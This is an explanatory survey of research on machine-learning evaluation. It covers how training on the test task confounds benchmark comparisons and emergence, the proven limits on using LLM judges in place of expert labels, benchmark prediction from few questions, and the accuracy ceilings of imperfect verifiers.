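Even with good labels, a comparison is unfair if some models have been trained for the test and others haven't. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied the practice of training models on material that resembles a benchmark's task, without using the test questions. Some developers add question-and-answer data to the text a model first learns from, while others choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. The team regarded this as legitimate, or at least impossible to prevent. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, a doctoral researcher in Hardt's department, led the paper, and ICLR selected it for a talk in 2025.

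The team tested 56 base models, meaning models without the later training that turns them into chatbots. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The two main benchmarks were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. To compare older and newer models that had used the same amount of computing, the team fitted this equation:

accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

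Here C is the computing used in the original training, c is the point where scores start to rise above chance, and α is how quickly they rise after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of the newer models. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The team then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining gaps were small and not statistically significant.

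This alone doesn't prove that the newer models had practised more, so the team tried to create the same gap on purpose. They gave the older models extra training and compared them with copies without it. The models with extra training gained an advantage similar to the newer models', and it disappeared once all models received further training.

They also changed the format of the questions. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks, researchers usually check which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format. When the team instead listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as on MMLU, the newer models did much better. Their advantage on MMLU disappeared when the team dropped the multiple-choice format. The newer models' advantage therefore came mostly from being better at answering multiple-choice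 questions, and probably not from having memorised the test or learned more facts.

Later evidence fits this explanation. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) covers one training run, in which the model became competent at completing statements of fact after 70,000 steps but at multiple-choice questions only after 99,000. This shows that a model can learn facts before it can pick them from a list, though it doesn't test the adjustment itself.

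The result for GSM8K is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 maths problems may well teach a model some maths. In that case, the newer models' advantage was a real skill that the older ones then acquired. The adjustment would still show where the skill came from, but someone who wants a model to solve maths problems without further training would be right to choose the newer one.

The adjustment also moved models in the rankings by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one model moved by 21. Progress since November 2023, measured by the best score for a given amount of computing, shrank to about a sixth of the unadjusted figure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues noted that this measure leaves out one improvement. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion after similar amounts of training computation, and a smaller model is much cheaper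 to run.

These figures cover models released by mid-2024, so they are little help in judging how much of the progress since then is due to practice. The team found similar patterns on five harder benchmarks and in 36 chat and instruction-following models, but these models were from the same period.

The paper also bears on emergence, the observation that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. On MMLU, the older models scored near chance until their training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations, then improved quickly. After extra training on 64,000 questions, they began to improve at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 17 times less. A straight line relating scores to the logarithm of computing then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that emergence largely vanishes after the adjustment. In the later abstract,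 they wrote that it gradually disappears as training on the task increases.

Other researchers had blamed apparent jumps on all-or-nothing scoring, where a nearly right answer counts the same as a completely wrong one. The jump on MMLU remained when the team used the Brier score, which uses the probability a model assigns to each answer. Practice on the task therefore explains a jump that the choice of score does not.

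Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues thought this made emergence much less ominous, because small models can reveal what larger ones will do. That works for abilities someone has already thought of and has training data for. But forecasters who worry about emergence often worry about abilities nobody has thought to test, and for those there is nothing to train the small models on.

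## How far AI judges and verifiers can replace human labels (2024 to 2026)

Noisy labels are good enough to rank two classifiers as long as the errors don't favour the worse one. This is the main condition in Dorner and Hardt's paper on single labels. By 2024, many developers were getting their labels from an LLM judge, a language model that scores the outputs of other models in place of a human. A judge is much cheaper than an expert, but its errors favour some models over others. For example, judges tend to rate their own outputs too highly, and they give higher scores to long answers and lists regardless of quality.

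In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that when researchers correct for such biases, a judge no more accurate than the model it scores can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. This is often the case when the model is new and may be better than all existing ones. ICLR selected the paper for a talk in 2025.

### Accurate judges, wrong rankings

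The paper deals with items scored 1 or 0, where an answer is right or wrong, safe or unsafe, or better or worse than a rival's. The ground-truth score comes from a trusted source, usually experts. The agreement rate is how often the judge's score matches the ground-truth score. Judge bias is the average score the judge gives a model minus that model's average ground-truth score.

Developers often justify a judge by how often it agrees with the truth, but this rate doesn't measure the direction of its errors. A judge with 90% agreement is wrong on 10% of items. It overrates a model's accuracy by 10 percentage points if every error is a wrong answer marked right, and underrates it by 10 if every error is a right answer marked wrong. The direction can differ between models, so 90% agreement on each model only guarantees the correct order if they are more than 20 points apart. To guarantee the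 order of models two points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

This is a worst case, but Dorner and colleagues also described a fairly natural way for rankings to go wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions. Model A is right on all of those and another 5%, and Model B is right on all of those and another 10%. The judge marks each model down only on questions where the model is right and the judge is wrong. It therefore gives A 95% and B 90%, although their true scores are 85% and 90%. Real classifiers' correct answers don't overlap this completely, but earlier research had found that the better of two classifiers is usually right on most items that the worse one gets right.

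The team also tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They used the answers of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters as the answer key to rank the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. Llama 3 answered 79% of the questions correctly, yet the resulting ranking was badly out of order, though not fully reversed. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but erred at random preserved the ranking almost perfectly.

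### Correcting a judge with a few expert labels

One remedy is to list a judge's known biases and correct for each, but nobody can be sure the list is complete, and a correction can make the results worse. One test in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) involved finding the best two of seven answers to each prompt. Correcting for length lowered the share of these top answers found from 0.58 to 0.52, because the reference ranking also rewarded detail.

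Debiasing methods avoid this problem by using some ground-truth labels to estimate the bias directly, whatever its cause. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt studied a method called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = average judge score on many items + average of (true score − judge score) on a few labelled items

Suppose a judge passes 91% of a model's answers on 20,000 items. Experts then label 500 other items, and the judge's average score on these is 1 point too high. The corrected estimate is 90%.

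The corrected estimate is right on average, but it may still be less precise than the plain average of the 500 expert labels if the judge makes many errors. Statisticians therefore take a weighted average of the two. With the best weight, adding a judge never reduces precision.

The sample efficiency factor, τ, is the number of ground-truth labels needed without the judge divided by the number needed with it, for the same precision. If τ is 2, then 500 labels plus a judge give the same precision as 1,000 labels without one.

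### Why the saving stops at a factor of two

Dorner and colleagues first proved a general bound:

τ ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's scores. The bound holds no matter how many items the judge scores. It covers every method that is right on average and uses only the judge's scores and a random sample of ground-truth labels. Among these methods, prediction-powered inference with the best weight is the most precise.

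The main theorem limits ρ² to 0.5 when the judge's agreement rate is at least 0.5 and no higher than the evaluated model's score, so τ is at most 2.

The table shows this calculation for a model that is right 90% of the time and two judges that each grade correctly 90% of the time.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers it passes | 95% | 88.9% |
| Wrong answers it catches | 45% | 100% |
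| Average score it gives the model | 91% | 80% |
| Judge bias | +1 point | −10 points |
| ρ² | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Highest possible τ | 1.21 | 1.8 |
| What 500 expert labels are worth with the judge | up to 607 labels | up to 900 labels |

The strict judge is more useful despite being far more biased, because prediction-powered inference removes the bias of either judge. A judge's usefulness then depends only on how well its verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones, and the lenient judge passes more than half of the wrong answers. A judge that passed a random 90% of the answers would be unbiased and would agree with the truth 82% of the time, but it wouldn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

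Even with the strict judge, τ stays below 2 because a strong model makes few mistakes. Out of 1,000 answers, the model gets 100 wrong. The strict judge marks all of these as wrong, but it also marks 100 right answers as wrong, so half of its failing verdicts are mistaken. If a judge catches every wrong answer and its agreement rate equals the model's score, the highest possible τ is twice that score, which is close to 2 only when the model is almost perfect. In the earlier example, where the models are right wherever the judge is, the limit is only 1.125.

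The limit rises gradually as the judge improves. In a more general version of the theorem, τ can reach 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and 20 if it makes a tenth as many.

### Tests on models from 2023 and 2024

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt calculated the highest possible τ from the correlations they observed on three benchmarks. On MMLU, where the judge's own answers served as the answer key, τ was often well below 2. It exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced experts in choosing the better of two chatbots' responses, τ came close to 2 for some of the six chatbots but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, another question-answering benchmark, τ stayed below 2 even when the strongest model they considered judged the weakest.

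Judges can also give probabilities instead of plain verdicts, which improved τ on MMLU. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, τ was still below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5, but slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. For probabilities, the team proved the factor-two limit only for prediction-powered inference.

These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it scores. A more serious limitation is that a judge on MMLU has to answer the question itself, which makes judging exactly as hard as the task. The MMLU results therefore show that the limit is realistic where its condition roughly holds, but not how often that condition holds in practice. MT-Bench is closer to how people use judges, but the team could use it to test only six models and one judge.

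### Ways around the limit

The most important exception is a task that is easier to judge than to do. A judge with a reference solution may be able to mark a proof it could never have written, so its agreement rate can be well above the model's score. Weaker models are another exception. Companies often choose them because they are cheap, and using a leading model as the judge may save more than half of the labels needed to evaluate them.

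Dorner and colleagues also allowed that a judge trained specifically for one task might beat the limit given plenty of training data, but its accuracy may not hold up on responses from newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on responses from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and tested them on responses from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. All nine combinations of judge model and training recipe did worse on the newer responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on newer responses helped in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, but it requires new ground-truth verdicts, which the judge was meant to reduce the need for. Singh and colleagues measured accuracy, not τ, so a specialised judge could still beat the limit for a while.

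The theorem also assumes that experts label a random sample. One alternative is stratified sampling, which divides the items into groups and samples each separately. A judge that is worse than the model overall may still be better in some groups. Splitting MMLU by subject made little difference. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, τ stayed below 2 in all 57 subjects. When those two models judged GPT-4, τ exceeded 2 in six subjects for one judge and in one subject for the other.

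A more flexible approach sends experts the items the judge is most likely to get wrong. According to *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), this helps most when the size of the judge's errors varies a lot between items. It helps less when the judge is inaccurate overall or costs nearly as much as the expert. A weak judge is likely to be inaccurate when it evaluates a strong model, so the approach may well help least where the factor-two limit applies.

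People often care less about a model's exact score than about which of two models is better. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, extended prediction-powered inference to the difference between two machine-translation systems. The share of human labels saved is about ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between human and automatic score differences. Saving half the labels still means a τ of 2. The main theorem doesn't rule out a larger saving here, because translation scores are not simply right or wrong. Gao and colleagues choose the best weight separately for each pair of systems. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt had warned that this gives each system several scores, so A could beat B and B beat C while C beats A.

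The most disputable assumption is that nothing is known in advance about the judge's errors on a new model. If the lenient judge were known to pass 95% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, its average score of 91% would mean that the model is right 90% of the time, and no new labels would be needed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a step in this direction by building the judge's rates of true and false acceptance into the estimate. *LLM judges on trial*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a related method, a statistical model that estimates the scores of AI models and the reliability of their graders together, including whether graders favour models from their own family.

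These methods don't contradict the theorem, since they use information it excludes, but that information may be out of date. If the lenient judge passed 65% of a new model's wrong answers instead of 55%, the calculation would give 92.5% instead of 90%, an error large enough to reverse the order of two leading models. Checking for such a change requires labels for the new model.

### Predicting a benchmark score from a few questions

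Even with free labels, running a large model on thousands of questions is expensive. Benchmark prediction is meant to reduce this cost by running a new model on a few questions and using older models' results to predict its score on the rest. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results for at least 84 models on each. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference.

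In one test, the methods learned from a random three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the others. In a harder test, they learned from the worse half and predicted the scores of the best 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
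| GP-IRT, the best earlier method, 50 questions | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW, 50 questions | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Plain average over 100 random questions | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The regression learns how older models' results on the 50 questions relate to their full scores. It worked better than most methods that choose the questions carefully, so the choice of questions seems to matter little. But it did far worse than a plain average for models better than any it had learned from.

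AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) was the only method that beat the plain average on stronger models. It works like prediction-powered inference but uses older models' results instead of a judge. It predicts which questions the new model will get right, then corrects the prediction using the 50 questions the model answered. Bad predictions therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

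In Zhang and colleagues' results for similar models, the regression's average error was 2.9 points with 50 questions, compared with 3.3 for a plain average over 100. This contradicts their conclusion that no method beats a plain average over twice as many questions, even for similar models. The conclusion does hold for stronger models. But the test on stronger models was harsher than what most developers face, because developers usually have results for the best existing models, not just the worse half.

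*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) presents a prediction method that can learn from older models' results even if those models answered different questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses disagreement between several predictors, among other signals, to estimate when a predicted score is reliable. This estimate would be most valuable for a model that is better than its predecessors, provided that the predictors don't all make the same mistake.

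### What an imperfect verifier can add

A verifier is a model or program that accepts or rejects another model's candidate answers. Developers use verifiers to get better answers without retraining the model, by sampling many answers and keeping one that passes. With a perfect verifier, enough samples will produce a right answer whenever the model has any chance of finding one. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the verifier makes mistakes. Dorner wrote the paper with Yatong Chen, André Cruz and Dorner's second adviser, Fanny Yang, and ICLR accepted it for 2026. In March 2026, it was listed first among the five selected publications on Dorner's homepage and was the only one without Hardt as a co-author.

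The simplest method is rejection sampling, which draws answers until the verifier accepts one. For a given question, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

accuracy = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of the model's answers that are right, T is the share of right answers the verifier accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If 30% of answers are right and the verifier accepts 80% of right and 20% of wrong ones, it accepts 24% of all answers correctly and 14% wrongly. About 63% of accepted answers are therefore right, and it takes 2.6 samples on average to get one.

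Most verifiers give a score, so a developer can raise the threshold for accepting an answer. Suppose a stricter threshold accepts 40% of right answers (T) and 5% of wrong ones (F). Accuracy rises to 77%, and the developer needs 6.5 samples on average. But the ratio of T to F at the strictest thresholds limits how high accuracy can go. If right answers are at most ten times as likely as wrong ones to get the highest scores, accuracy can't exceed 81%, however many samples the developer draws. This limit disappears only if some right answers score higher than every wrong one.

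The more common method is best-of-N, which draws a fixed number of answers and returns the one with the highest score. Dorner and colleagues proved that it has the same upper limit on accuracy as rejection sampling. Under a mild condition on the verifier, rejection sampling is at least as accurate for the same average number of samples. Best-of-N is still more practical in some ways, because the developer knows in advance how many answers to draw and can draw them all at once.

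The ceiling is hard to predict from results with few samples. The gain at first depends mostly on whether the verifier rejects clearly bad answers, but with many samples it depends on whether the verifier can distinguish between the answers that look best. The team proved that good early results can be followed by no further improvement or by eventual perfect accuracy. The proof covers all possible verifiers, and real ones may behave more predictably, but the problem also appeared in the experiments. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at first, and the larger one did better only with more samples.

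The team drew 1,000 answers per question to estimate the verifier's acceptance rates on individual questions. With these estimates, the formulas closely predicted the accuracy of both methods. This confirms the mathematics, but forecasting the ceiling this way is impractical because it requires knowing which answers are right. Very few answers reach the strictest thresholds, so a developer would have to check many answers to estimate the ratio of T to F there.

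*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that how far a method falls short of the best possible one also depends on how well the model's answers cover the good ones. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that verifiers improve with finer scores, repeated checks and separate criteria, and that better verifiers make best-of-N more accurate on long tasks such as writing code with tools. The benefit of finer scores fits the theory, since a coarse score gives many answers the same top mark and the choice between them is then random.

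The ceiling may matter for training too. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for answers that a verifier accepts, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Dorner and colleagues proved that as this penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible model answers as rejection sampling would. With a fixed verifier and threshold, such a model would reproduce the verifier's mistakes, and further training against the same verdicts would not remove them.
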